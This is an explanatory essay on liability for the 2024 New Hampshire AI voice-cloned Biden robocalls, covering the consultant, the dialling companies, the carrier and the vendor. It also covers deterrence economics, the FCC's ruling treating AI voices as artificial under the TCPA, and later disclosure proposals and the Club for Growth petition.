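# Who is held liable for an AI voice-cloning election scheme: the consultant, the carrier, the vendor and the law

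## The New Hampshire calls of January 2024 and everyone who had a part in them

On the evening of Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a Democratic political consultant, wrote the script, and Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, produced the audio with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Two affiliated Texas dialling companies, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, placed the calls, and the carrier Lingo Telecom put some of them onto the public phone network. State prosecutors, a federal regulator and a group of voters later pursued different participants under different laws.

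Voice cloning means using AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person. The result is a deepfake, meaning realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video of someone saying or doing something they did not. A robocall is an automatically dialled call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Spoofing means sending a false caller ID so that the call seems to come from another number. Kramer used both voice cloning and spoofing.

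### The political setting

Biden's name was not on the New Hampshire ballot. The Democratic Party had put South Carolina first in its primary calendar, and Biden stayed out of New Hampshire's earlier contest in deference to that decision. His supporters organised a campaign asking voters to write in his name. Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state party, was treasurer of Granite for America, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of a candidate) behind the campaign. The campaign needed supporters to turn out, so a message telling likely Democratic voters to stay at home worked directly against it.

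Kramer had also worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Biden, which paid him $260,000 in December and January. The campaign denounced the calls and said the money was for getting on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, according to the Associated Press article *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024). Kramer also says the campaign knew nothing about the calls, and no investigator has publicly linked the campaign to them.

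### How Kramer put the calls together

Kramer had tried the technique before. In September 2023, according to the League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024), he sent 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina a poll question in an AI-generated imitation of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice. He has since claimed that the imitation got four times the response rate of a generic automated voice. Carpenter says he made that audio too.

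The fullest record of what followed is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against Kramer from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks and broadcasting. The order draws on subpoenaed emails and a recorded interview with Kramer. On Friday, 19 January, he asked Voice Broadcasting to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed Carpenter the script, and Carpenter returned two versions of the audio at 10:13. Kramer's father, who keeps track of such payments for him, sent Carpenter $150 through the payment app Venmo. The Daily Beast reported in *Magician Says Dem Operative Hired Him to Make Fake Biden Robocall* that the audio cost $1 and took under 20 minutes to produce.

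That same Saturday Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting a list of people he considered likely to vote in the Democratic primary. The audio followed about half an hour later. He wanted dialling to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, with the recording played whether a person or an answering machine picked up.

The script correctly named the coming primary, accused Republicans of drawing other voters into it, and used "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's that Kramer said he chose because it gets attention. It then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Eligible voters can vote in both elections. The script never stated outright that primary voters would give up their vote in November, but the word "save" implied it, and the FCC treated that implication as a false statement of material fact.

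On Sunday Kramer supplied the caller ID. He told investigators that he wanted a number with a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and one belonging to someone connected with the write-in campaign. He found Sullivan's name and mobile number in the super PAC's federal filings. Voice Broadcasting then proposed a closing sentence, in a different voice, telling recipients to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls, and added it with Kramer's permission.

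At about 6:17, a man phoned Sullivan and told her he had just had a political call from her number. She shrugged it off, but by about eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from strangers. She left a restaurant dinner to deal with them, and on Monday morning she reported the matter to the state attorney general's office.

Recipients tended to find the voice more believable than the advice. Gail Huntley, a voter whose account appears in the League of Women Voters complaint, recognised Biden's voice at once and at first thought someone had taken his words out of context. James Fieseher, one of three voters who joined the League in suing, listened for 15 to 20 seconds before the request not to vote made him realise the call was fake. All three voters who sued voted anyway. Kramer cites Biden's easy win as a write-in candidate as evidence that he suppressed no votes, but Biden could have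 won easily even if the calls kept some people at home.

### How many calls

Published accounts give different totals for the calls, mostly because they count different things. Voice Broadcasting, using Life Corporation's equipment, placed 9,581 calls with Sullivan's number as the caller ID, the last at 7:12 p.m. That figure comes from Life's answer to an FCC subpoena and covers every call the dialling companies reported sending.

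The figure of 3,978 comes from Lingo's own records and counts only the calls it received from Life that day. Lingo was an originating carrier, the first phone company to put a call onto the public network. Life sent only part of its traffic to Lingo, so the rest presumably entered through other carriers.

Lingo reported a third figure on 15 May 2024, shortly before the FCC proposed a penalty against it. It said it had handled 13,235 calls from Life carrying Sullivan's number. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against Lingo, the FCC mentioned this figure only in a footnote, explaining that it had come too late to check, and left it out of the penalty. The figure exceeds Life's own total for the whole operation. Repeated attempts to reach the same phone might explain some of the gap, but that is a guess, and 9,581 remains the better-supported total.

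Some discrepancies are simple mistakes. The voters' complaint transposes two digits of the total number of calls, giving 9,851 instead of 9,581. In its *Order* (2025) in their lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire wrote that the FCC had attributed all 9,581 calls to Lingo, when the FCC had attributed 3,978. Kramer mentioned only 5,000 voters in his public statement, about half the number of calls his contractor placed, as Main quoted for CNN in *Former consultant for Dean Phillips' campaign admits to role in fake Biden*.

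### The traceback and the magician

Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen but not the records that phone companies keep of who handed them each call. A traceback follows those records back from the recipient's carrier, one company at a time.

Two call-monitoring services, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped identify the recordings. The state's election lawyers then asked the Industry Traceback Group, the consortium registered with the FCC for this work, to trace particular calls. The group traced them to Lingo, which named Life as its customer. On 6 February the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), publicly identified Life and a man named Walter Monk as the source. Lingo had already suspended Life's service.

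According to the voters' complaint, Monk controls both Life and Voice Broadcasting through a holding company. In a subpoena response dated 7 February, Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting had used Life's equipment and that the client was Kramer. The FCC therefore had Kramer's name more than two weeks before the public did.

The morning after the calls, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to a news story and wrote "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter says that when he rang back, Kramer told him to delete their emails and said nobody could trace a spoofed call. After learning of the criminal investigation, Carpenter grew nervous and contacted a reporter at NBC News, which published his account on 23 February. He supported it with text messages, call logs and payment records. Axios reported Kramer's admission two days later in *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024). Carpenter's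 disclosure made Kramer's role public and gave investigators a witness to the making of the audio, but they had already traced the calls to Kramer through phone records.

### Kramer's explanation

Kramer said in an interview with Ramer (2024) for *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that he was sounding an alarm about AI. He said that campaigns and super PACs were preparing to use it harmfully, that regulators were too slow, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. He estimated that he had spent about $500 and generated $5 million worth of media coverage. He said he had planned to stay quiet until after South Carolina's primary in late February.

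Some of the evidence fits this account. He told investigators that he picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts and that he knew she would "blow it up", which suggests he wasn't trying to keep the calls quiet. But the instruction to delete emails, and a month of silence that ended only when Carpenter spoke, suggest otherwise. The voters also allege that he was pitching AI robocalls to potential clients when he ran the Graham test, so he may have had a commercial interest in showing that they worked.

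The dispute over Kramer's motive matters less legally than it might seem. Someone who deceives several thousand voters to make a point about deception still intends to deceive them. The FCC treated the cloned voice, the misleading script and the spoofed number as evidence of what Kramer intended the recipients to believe.

### Three kinds of liability

The state brings criminal charges and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can mean prison. In New Hampshire, it is an offence to knowingly attempt to deter someone from voting by fraudulent or misleading means, and a separate offence to impersonate a candidate.

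An agency enforces regulatory liability through orders and fines within its own field, and it cannot imprison anyone. The FCC calls its fines forfeitures. It proposes an amount in a notice, takes a response, and then issues a forfeiture order, as it did when it fined Kramer $6 million. It fined him under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits spoofing with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC holds carriers to separate rules on how they vouch for the caller IDs they pass along.

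In a private civil case, the people affected sue for money or for a court order to prevent a repeat, and they need to show only that their account is more likely true than not. The New Hampshire voters sued under the Voting Rights Act, which bars intimidating or coercing voters or trying to, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts artificial and prerecorded voices in calls and lets recipients sue. They also sued under two state statutes on political calls, one requiring recorded messages to disclose who is behind them and the other forbidding callers to misrepresent where a call comes from.

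One phone call can lead to a prosecution for trying to keep someone from voting, FCC action over the false number, and a claim by the person who answered. Several of these laws require knowledge or intent, and the participants' own accounts of what they knew need some care. Carpenter says he believed he was working for Biden's campaign and was surprised by how Kramer used the audio, yet the script he worked from already told voters to save their vote for November. The dialling companies, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting Corporation (2024), say Kramer alone was responsible for planning, creating and sending the call, and Kramer says they had no idea what he was doing. But Voice Broadcasting had suggested the extra sentence, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire observed that this strongly implied the company was familiar with the message.

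The table sets out each participant's role and the laws that could apply on the facts alleged.

| Participant | What it did | What it knew, by its own account | Law that could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer, consultant | Wrote the script, commissioned the audio, chose the voters and the caller ID, ordered the calls | Everything; says he acted deliberately and alone, to warn about AI | State criminal law on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate; Truth in Caller ID Act; private suit by voters |
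| Paul Carpenter, maker of the audio | Cloned Biden's voice from Kramer's script for $150 | Thought the job was for Biden's campaign; did not know how Kramer would use the audio | State voter-suppression law, if prosecutors could prove that he knew the purpose |
| ElevenLabs, vendor | Supplied the voice-cloning software | No account in the FCC's order, which relies on press reports and an outside audio analysis to identify the software | No obvious fit among the calling and election laws invoked in the case; its own usage rules bound its customers |
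| Voice Broadcasting, dialling company | Took Kramer's order, added the opt-out sentence, placed 9,581 calls | Denies wilful conduct; says Kramer alone was responsible | Truth in Caller ID Act and state voter-suppression law, if it had the required knowledge or intent; private suit under the Voting Rights Act, TCPA and state election law |
| Life Corporation, its affiliate | Provided the equipment and service, passed calls to carriers | Same position as Voice Broadcasting | The same laws; New Hampshire sent it a cease-and-desist order under the voter-suppression statute |
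| Lingo Telecom, originating carrier | Put at least 3,978 calls onto the network and vouched for the false number | First said a switch had vouched for the calls inadvertently, later that its contract with Life had verified the number | FCC rules on caller ID authentication; private suit by voters |

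## How the law deters, and when to penalise an intermediary instead of the wrongdoer

Prosecutors, the FCC and the voters all had a choice of whom to pursue over the New Hampshire calls. A penalty can punish, compensate or deter, and the right defendant can depend on the aim. To deter the next scheme, a penalty may persuade someone considering it to drop the idea, or it may lead a company whose help they need to refuse. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem since the 1960s, though their work focused more on burglars, power companies and accountants than on phone calls.

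### The expected penalty

The usual starting point is the work of the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. If *Y* is what the offence brings in, *F* the punishment expressed in money and *p* the chance of conviction, then the offender's expected utility is

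*p* × *U*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* stands for how much a given sum is worth to that person. Someone indifferent to risk regards a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 as equivalent to losing $100, and for them the expression shrinks to *Y* − *pF*. Writing *G* for the gain over the best lawful alternative, the threat of punishment deters the act when

*p* × *F* > *G*

Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimate of *p*. By Carpenter's account, Kramer thought spoofed calls were untraceable. A person who believes that puts *p* close to zero, so even a very large fine, multiplied by *p*, is a small threat.

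For people indifferent to risk, only the probability of conviction (*p*) multiplied by the fine (*F*) matters, so halving *p* and doubling *F* leaves deterrence unchanged. This trade is attractive to a government because investigators cost money and a higher fine doesn't. Judges have tended to distrust it. Becker quotes one of them, Lord Shawness, who wrote that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment". In Becker's model this holds only if offenders enjoy risk; if they dislike it, severity has the stronger effect. The early statistical work he cites, on seven felonies across American states, usually found that the probability of conviction had the larger effect. Robbery and car theft in the 1960s are a weak guide to how political consultants behave, but Becker also notes, more generally, that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are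 severe, so raising *F* can lower *p*.

### When the fine is larger than the offender's means

A fine also has to come from somewhere. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of people who are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little money, or money too hard to reach, for a fine or damages award to bite. As Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, put it, a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as they would treat one of $30,000, since they cannot lose more than they have. If *W* is the amount an enforcer could actually collect, the condition becomes

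*p* × min(*F*, *W*) > *G*

The table applies this to an imaginary consultant. The $6 million matches the FCC's fine on Kramer, but the other figures are invented and are not estimates of his means or chances.

| Invented case | Chance of penalty | Fine | Within reach | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine taken at face value | 10% | $6 million | Unlimited | $600,000 |
| The same fine on someone with limited means | 10% | $6 million | $200,000 | $20,000 |
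| Fine raised tenfold | 10% | $60 million | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of penalty doubled | 20% | $6 million | $200,000 | $40,000 |

A scheme worth $50,000 to this consultant looks like a clear loss in the first row and attractive in the other three. The last two rows also give a reason to prefer more certain punishment over larger fines, whatever anyone's attitude to risk. Once the fine exceeds what the offender can pay, increasing it adds no deterrence, but increasing the chance of catching them still does.

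In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that defendants who cannot be found should be treated as a separate problem from defendants who cannot pay, though writers on the subject have often combined the two. The New Hampshire case supports the distinction. Life Corporation gave the FCC Kramer's name 17 days after the calls. Such quick tracing raises *p*, the probability of finding the wrongdoer, but does not improve the wrongdoer's ability to pay.

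A legislature can address the shortage of money directly by requiring people in a risky trade to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that either rule can shut out people of modest means who would have behaved well, and that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful when the insurer cannot observe how careful the customer is. Neither rule suits election fraud, because an asset requirement for political consultants would keep out small and new firms, and an insurance contract covering deliberate deception may be void as contrary to public policy.

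Prison threatens something other than money, so Shavell thought it could deter people whom the risk of losing their assets would not, but he counted its high cost to society against it. He also suggested extending liability to another party, provided that party has assets at stake and some control over what the wrongdoer does.

### Penalising the company in the middle

The case for leaving intermediaries alone starts from legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That is usually the wrongdoer. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) gives the example of a person about to upload a sexual deepfake. Not uploading it costs that person nothing, whereas the platform has to pay for staff and software to find it and take it down. Kramer could likewise have prevented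 the calls at no cost by not ordering them.

But the person who could most easily prevent the harm may not respond to the threat of a penalty. Spier and Van Loo note that bad actors online are often anonymous, abroad or short of money, and that intermediaries may profit from their business. They consider the case for holding an intermediary liable strongest when the victims are bystanders who don't deal with it. A platform that endangers its own users risks losing them, but it has no such reason to protect outsiders. Voters who answer a robocall are outsiders, because the dialling company's customer is the person who ordered the calls.

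*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) sets out when liability should reach a second party. The paper is about computer viruses, but its reasoning is general. If the wrongdoer is easy to identify and able to pay, and if the parties can readily bargain with each other, the law can let them allocate responsibility by contract. If either condition fails, there is a case for making the second party liable when it is well placed to detect or prevent the wrong, or when its business unavoidably causes some harm. In the latter case, having to pay for the harm will lead it to charge more and do less of the business.

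In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman named one form of intermediary liability "gatekeeper liability", meaning liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant can do this by refusing to sign off a client's false accounts, and a carrier can do it by refusing a caller's traffic.

Such penalties can work because a gatekeeper often gains very little from any single wrong. Suppose a carrier earns one cent per call and can be penalised $1,000 for each unlawful one, both figures again invented. The carrier loses money on unlawful calls if more than 1 in 100,000 of them is penalised. By contrast, the imaginary consultant would give up a $50,000 scheme only if there were at least a one-in-four chance of losing everything the law could take.

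The carrier's arithmetic holds only if the carrier can pay, and small phone and dialling companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell showed that the form of the liability rule then matters a good deal. Suppose a dialling company has $30,000 and could do $100,000 worth of harm by running a fraudulent campaign. It can spend $5,000 checking its clients, which cuts the chance of such a campaign from 20% to 10%. The check is worth making because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If the company is liable whether or not it checks, checking cuts its expected liability by only 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so it won't check. If a proper check frees it from liability, checking cuts its expected liability by 20% of $30,000, or $6,000, so it will check.

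Tying liability to a duty of care can also make companies more willing to look for wrongdoing. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) reports the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's point that a company liable regardless of its efforts has a reason not to look, because whatever it finds may become evidence against it. A know-your-customer duty, which requires a carrier or vendor to check who its customers are and what they may do, removes much of that reason. However, a company that makes the required checks pays nothing for the harm that still gets through, so it has no reason to scale back a dangerous line of business.

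### Where the arithmetic fails

Some people break the law for attention or for a cause. Becker's definition of the gain covers them, since he counts income that is "monetary plus psychic", but fines may not deter them. If the imaginary consultant with $200,000 valued media coverage at $300,000, a small fraction of what Kramer claimed his was worth, even a certain fine would not be enough, because the consultant could pay at most $200,000. A trial may add to the reward by bringing more coverage. Prison is the more plausible threat to such a person, because their wealth does not limit the sentence.

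Actors abroad are a different problem, because there may be almost no chance of convicting them and almost no money within the courts' reach. In 2020 American prosecutors dropped their case against the Russian company Concord Management and Consulting, saying it had "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction". But a foreign caller still needs a phone company to bring the call into the United States, and the law can reach that company.

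Gatekeeper penalties also fail when they lead carriers to drop customers who are probably honest. Suppose a customer's million calls a month earn the carrier $10,000, and the carrier sees a 1% chance that 5,000 of them will prove unlawful and cost it $1,000 each. The expected penalty is $50,000, so the carrier does best to drop the customer, even though the customer is 99% likely to be honest. If a $500 check on the customer would satisfy the law, the carrier can keep the account.

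This over-deterrence is the standard objection to intermediary liability. Lichtman and Posner accept that driving away lawful customers does harm, because other people benefit when those customers are connected, but they would address that harm with a subsidy rather than immunity. They observe that towns enforce the health code even though restaurants bring trade to their neighbours. Their answer is weaker for election calls, because a legislature seems unlikely to subsidise political robocalls, and the customers that nervous carriers turned away would include lawful campaigns trying to reach voters.

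Copyright law offers some evidence of both effects. American platforms can lose their protection from copyright claims if they leave up material they know to be infringing. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated, and that the vast majority ended in removal. Intermediaries can evidently police huge volumes of material when the law gives them a reason to. But many commentators complain that platforms also remove lawful material to avoid liability.

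Lichtman and Posner themselves would not make a telephone company liable for crank calls. The company could detect many of them by watching calling patterns, but this would intrude on privacy and interfere with legitimate calls. Mass political calls are an easier case because they arrive by the thousand from a business customer, so a carrier can vet them all by checking that customer, without listening to anyone's conversation.

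### Five tests for each participant

These arguments reduce to five questions to ask about every link in the chain, from the consultant to the vendor.

1. Can investigators identify it? The answer largely sets *p*. Licensed companies with fixed addresses are easier to find than individuals, and a traceback identifies the carriers along the route.

2. Can it pay? What matters is the money an enforcer could collect, after bankruptcy, hidden assets and foreign borders have taken their share. Where the answer is no, only prison or a ban on doing business is likely to have much effect.

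3. Could it have known? A company with no means of telling unlawful customers from lawful ones can respond to a penalty only by serving fewer of both. Ignorance that a company has arranged for itself is a poor excuse, and Lichtman and Posner criticise courts for accepting it, for instance from taxi businesses that put each cab in a separate corporation.

4. Could it have stopped the act cheaply? The cost includes the lawful business it would have turned away as well as the staff and software.

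5. Can the wrongdoer go round it? Kraakman thought that, for deliberate wrongdoing, the success of gatekeeping depends largely on how easily people can take their business from an honest gatekeeper to a less scrupulous one. If nine carriers in ten refuse a caller and the tenth accepts, the calls still go out. Carpenter's audio was so cheap and quick to make that, if he had turned the job down, Kramer would probably have had little trouble finding someone else to do it.

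## The federal ruling that AI voices count as artificial voices

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC announced that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the TCPA. The ruling allowed regulators, state attorneys general and call recipients to penalise a caller without proving intent to deceive. A caller is liable for a call to a mobile phone if they used an artificial or recorded voice without the recipient's consent.

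The TCPA, which Congress passed in 1991, does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". The FCC's unanimous ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), concludes that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them".

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. On 16 January 2024, five days before Kramer's New Hampshire calls went out, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. None of the comments the FCC received opposed that reading. Because the FCC presented its decision as confirming what the Act already meant, the ruling took effect on release.

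The ruling changed little for a call like Kramer's. The dialling companies played every recipient the same audio file, so the voice was "prerecorded" whether or not it was also artificial. The ruling matters more for software that composes its answers during a live conversation. The FCC refused to exempt technology said to be equivalent to a live agent. It relied partly on a 2020 decision that the Act still applies when a call-centre worker uses a soundboard, clicking on recorded phrases instead of speaking.

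Robocalls that use AI-generated voices remain legal, subject to the same restrictions as any other recorded call, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The headline of the FCC's press release (2024) overstated the ruling by announcing that the agency had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

### What a political caller must do

The restrictions depend on the kind of phone. A campaign needs the recipient's prior express consent to call a mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) sometimes says this consent must be written, but the FCC requires written consent only for messages that advertise or sell something. A voter's spoken agreement on the doorstep is therefore enough for political calls, though the campaign may have trouble proving it later.

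Rules are looser for landlines. FCC guidance for election seasons allows up to three political robocalls to a residential landline in any 30-day period without consent. The agency adopted that cap in 2020 and affirmed it in 2022, according to *FCC Limits Unconsented-to Robocalls to Residential Lines* (2023) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that had pressed for the limits. Callers who use the exemption must also let people opt out of further calls.

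On either kind of phone, the message must begin by naming whoever is responsible for the call, and it must give a contact number. In October 2025 the FCC proposed amending the number requirement as part of a wider loosening of TCPA rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

| Type of call | Consent | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded or AI-voiced political call to a mobile | Required, but not necessarily in writing | Name the caller at the start and give a contact number |
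| The same call to a residential landline | Not required | Name the caller and give a number; no more than three calls in 30 days; honour opt-outs |
| Recorded or AI-voiced sales call to either | Required in writing | Name the caller and give a number; offer an automated opt-out |
| Call from a volunteer who dials by hand and speaks in person | Not required | The artificial-voice rules do not apply |

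Kramer worked from a list of likely primary voters, which is not a record of consent, so his calls to mobiles very probably broke the rule. It is less clear whether his calls to landlines did. One call per household fell well within the cap, but the only opt-out was Sullivan's number, and she had no power to stop the calls. A court could find that he lost the exemption by making the opt-out useless. The violation would then depend on the false phone number, not on the cloned voice.

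### Who can enforce the rule

A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per call, or for their actual loss if that is greater. If the caller acted wilfully or knowingly, the court can triple the award, to $1,500 per call at the basic rate. State attorneys general can seek the same sums for their residents when a caller has made a pattern of such calls.

The FCC can impose larger penalties. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the FCC fined a company and its owners $5,134,500, or $4,500 per call, for 1,141 robocalls made in 2020 to frighten people out of voting by mail.

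If all 9,581 of the New Hampshire calls had gone to the mobiles of people who had not consented, the recipients' damages would total about $4.8 million at the basic rate of $500 per call and $14.4 million at the tripled rate. But few people will hire a lawyer over $500, so private enforcement depends on class actions or on advocacy groups willing to bring a case.

Private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for an agency to act, but voters, like the government, cannot collect money from a judgment-proof consultant. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to sue the companies that carried out the work. In the New Hampshire voters' lawsuit, one issue was whether a dialling company "initiates" a call.

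The FCC also cannot go to court to collect unpaid fines and must refer them to the Department of Justice. It referred nine robocall cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and the Congressional Research Service found that the department actively pursued collection in two. In 2024 the department agreed to a $10 million penalty with a company that had helped transmit billions of illegal calls, then suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

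### What the rule does not cover

Under the TCPA, a cloned-voice call to a mobile requires the recipient's consent, whether or not the message is true. A candidate who clones their own voice to give the correct date of an election breaks this rule if the recipient has not agreed to such calls. The rule does not prohibit a consultant from cloning an opponent's voice and lying to someone who has signed up for the consultant's recorded calls. That consultant would probably breach the duty to give their real identity, and perhaps other laws, but the TCPA has no separate penalty for stealing a voice.

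The ruling played no part in either New Hampshire penalty. The FCC fined Kramer for spoofing Sullivan's number, and Lingo paid $1 million to settle allegations that it had broken the rules on vouching for caller IDs. To fine Kramer under the TCPA's mobile-phone rule, the agency would have had to establish which calls reached mobiles and which recipients had consented. Spoofing was easier to prove because every call showed the same number, which helps explain why the FCC fined him for that instead.

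The Act restricts calls made with an autodialler, which is equipment that dials numbers automatically, or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Under the FCC's ruling, either one is sufficient. The Congressional Research Service writes that a targeted scam, such as a single call in the cloned voice of a grandchild asking for money, would legally be a robocall only if the scammer also used an autodialler, which seems wrong.

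The ruling is harder to apply when a person speaks live and software converts their voice into someone else's. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because nobody is speaking, but in this case somebody is. The soundboard decision suggests that a person's involvement doesn't settle whether a voice is artificial, but it concerned recorded clips.

In Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, the consumer group's president, Robert Weissman, welcomed the ruling as "desperately needed" but said that, through no fault of the FCC's, it was not enough to protect elections.

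### Whether courts must follow the FCC

When the FCC issued the ruling, most federal trial courts would have considered themselves bound by it. The Hobbs Act requires challenges to FCC orders to be filed directly in the appeals courts within 60 days. Many judges took this to mean that a trial court could not disagree with an FCC order in a later lawsuit between private parties.

The Supreme Court rejected that view in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. A chiropractic practice had sued under the TCPA over unsolicited fax advertisements. During the case, the FCC decided that the Act's fax provisions did not cover faxes received through online services, and the lower courts followed that decision, to the practice's detriment. The justices held, six to three, that a trial court in such a suit must interpret the Act for itself, and that it must respect the agency's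 view but is not bound by it.

Trial judges soon used this freedom on other parts of the Act. In July 2025, one in Illinois held that text messages are not "calls" under the do-not-call provisions, contrary to the FCC's position, while judges elsewhere held that they are. It is harder to find a decision since *McLaughlin* that directly addresses whether the Act covers cloned voices. The closest appellate language comes from an earlier case, *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), which the FCC cited in its ruling. There, a federal appeals court described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence", but the case was about text messages, so the remark did not decide anything about voices.

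The FCC's reading will probably survive anyway, because it is the most natural reading of the words. Geoffrey Starks, then a commissioner, asked in his statement on the ruling what voice cloning could be if not the use of an artificial voice. A defendant who played the same audio file to thousands of people would also have to argue that it wasn't prerecorded. Plaintiffs face more risk when software converses live or a person speaks through a voice converter.

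### The two disclosure proposals

The FCC made two further proposals in 2024 that would have required people to be told when they were hearing AI. One would have required radio and television stations to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated material and, if so, to announce it on air. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, had joined the unanimous vote on AI voices but opposed this proposal. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) objected that the agency was taking up an initiative backed by the Democratic National Committee and imposing new rules on political speech "at the eleventh hour" before an election.

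The other proposal, from August 2024, dealt with calls and texts. It would have defined an "AI-generated call" and, according to the lawyer Kathleen Scott of Wiley Rein, required callers to make new disclosures when they seek consent and when they place the call. Comments were due in October 2024, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* (2024).

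Neither proposal appears to have become a rule. Carr has chaired the FCC since January 2025, so the advertising proposal is unlikely to be revived. The Congressional Research Service's review of FCC robocall activity up to May 2026 mentions no AI disclosure rule for calls, and it lists disclosure as something a pending bill, the QUIET Act, would introduce. The bill would also double the maximum penalties for certain TCPA violations in which the caller used AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. The TCPA does not currently penalize impersonation. When the review appeared, Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls that session.

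A disclosure rule would have given enforcers another violation that is easy to prove, and it would have covered calls to landlines as well as mobiles. Kramer would not have complied with it, because disclosing that the voice was computer-generated would have exposed the impersonation of the president.

### The Club for Growth petition

By 2026 the FCC was considering whether to relax the consent rule for political callers. On 31 August the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked it to allow noncommercial political calls to mobiles using a recorded or AI-generated voice without prior consent. The permission would apply to political callers of any party. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group proposed the conditions that already apply to landlines, including the cap of three calls per caller in 30 days, and accepted that recipients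 must not be charged for the calls.

The group called its request a petition for a waiver, but the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) notes that the group also seeks an exemption from the Act. The FCC can waive its own regulations but not a statute. It can exempt calls to mobile phones only because Congress gave it that power, and only if the calls are free to the recipient and meet conditions that protect privacy. After *McLaughlin*, an exemption based on power granted by Congress should also be safer in court than an interpretation of the Act.

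The petitioner's main argument is about free speech. The FCC has already exempted some calls to mobiles about package deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments. David McIntosh, the group's president, argued in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026) that the Constitution protects a conversation with a voter at least as strongly as a delivery update. The group also wants to reach voters in more languages and improve polling. It sees little sense in stricter rules for mobiles than for landlines.

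McIntosh's comparison with deliveries has some force, but someone expecting a parcel usually wants to know when it will arrive, and a voter has not ordered a campaign message. The Supreme Court heard a version of the free-speech argument in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), in which political groups challenged the mobile-phone restriction because Congress had exempted calls collecting government-backed debts. The Court agreed that the exemption unconstitutionally favoured one kind of speech, but it struck out only the exemption, so political callers still needed consent. A court persuaded by McIntosh's comparison might likewise remove the delivery exemption instead of extending it.

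Opponents have criticized the proposed safeguards. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, points out that the cap applies to each caller separately, so 20 campaigns and committees could together call the same voter 60 times in a month. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, which is a long time just before an election. EPIC also objected to the lack of a workable definition, a serious problem for an exemption that depends on which calls are political.

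Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three sitting commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned more specifically that conversational AI could make false promises about a candidate or give voters inaccurate information (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Laws against voter intimidation and deception would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that granting the request could weaken a major deterrent. Lack of consent alone would no longer give a voter a claim over a cloned-voice call to a mobile phone, and enforcers would more often have to prove deception or intent.

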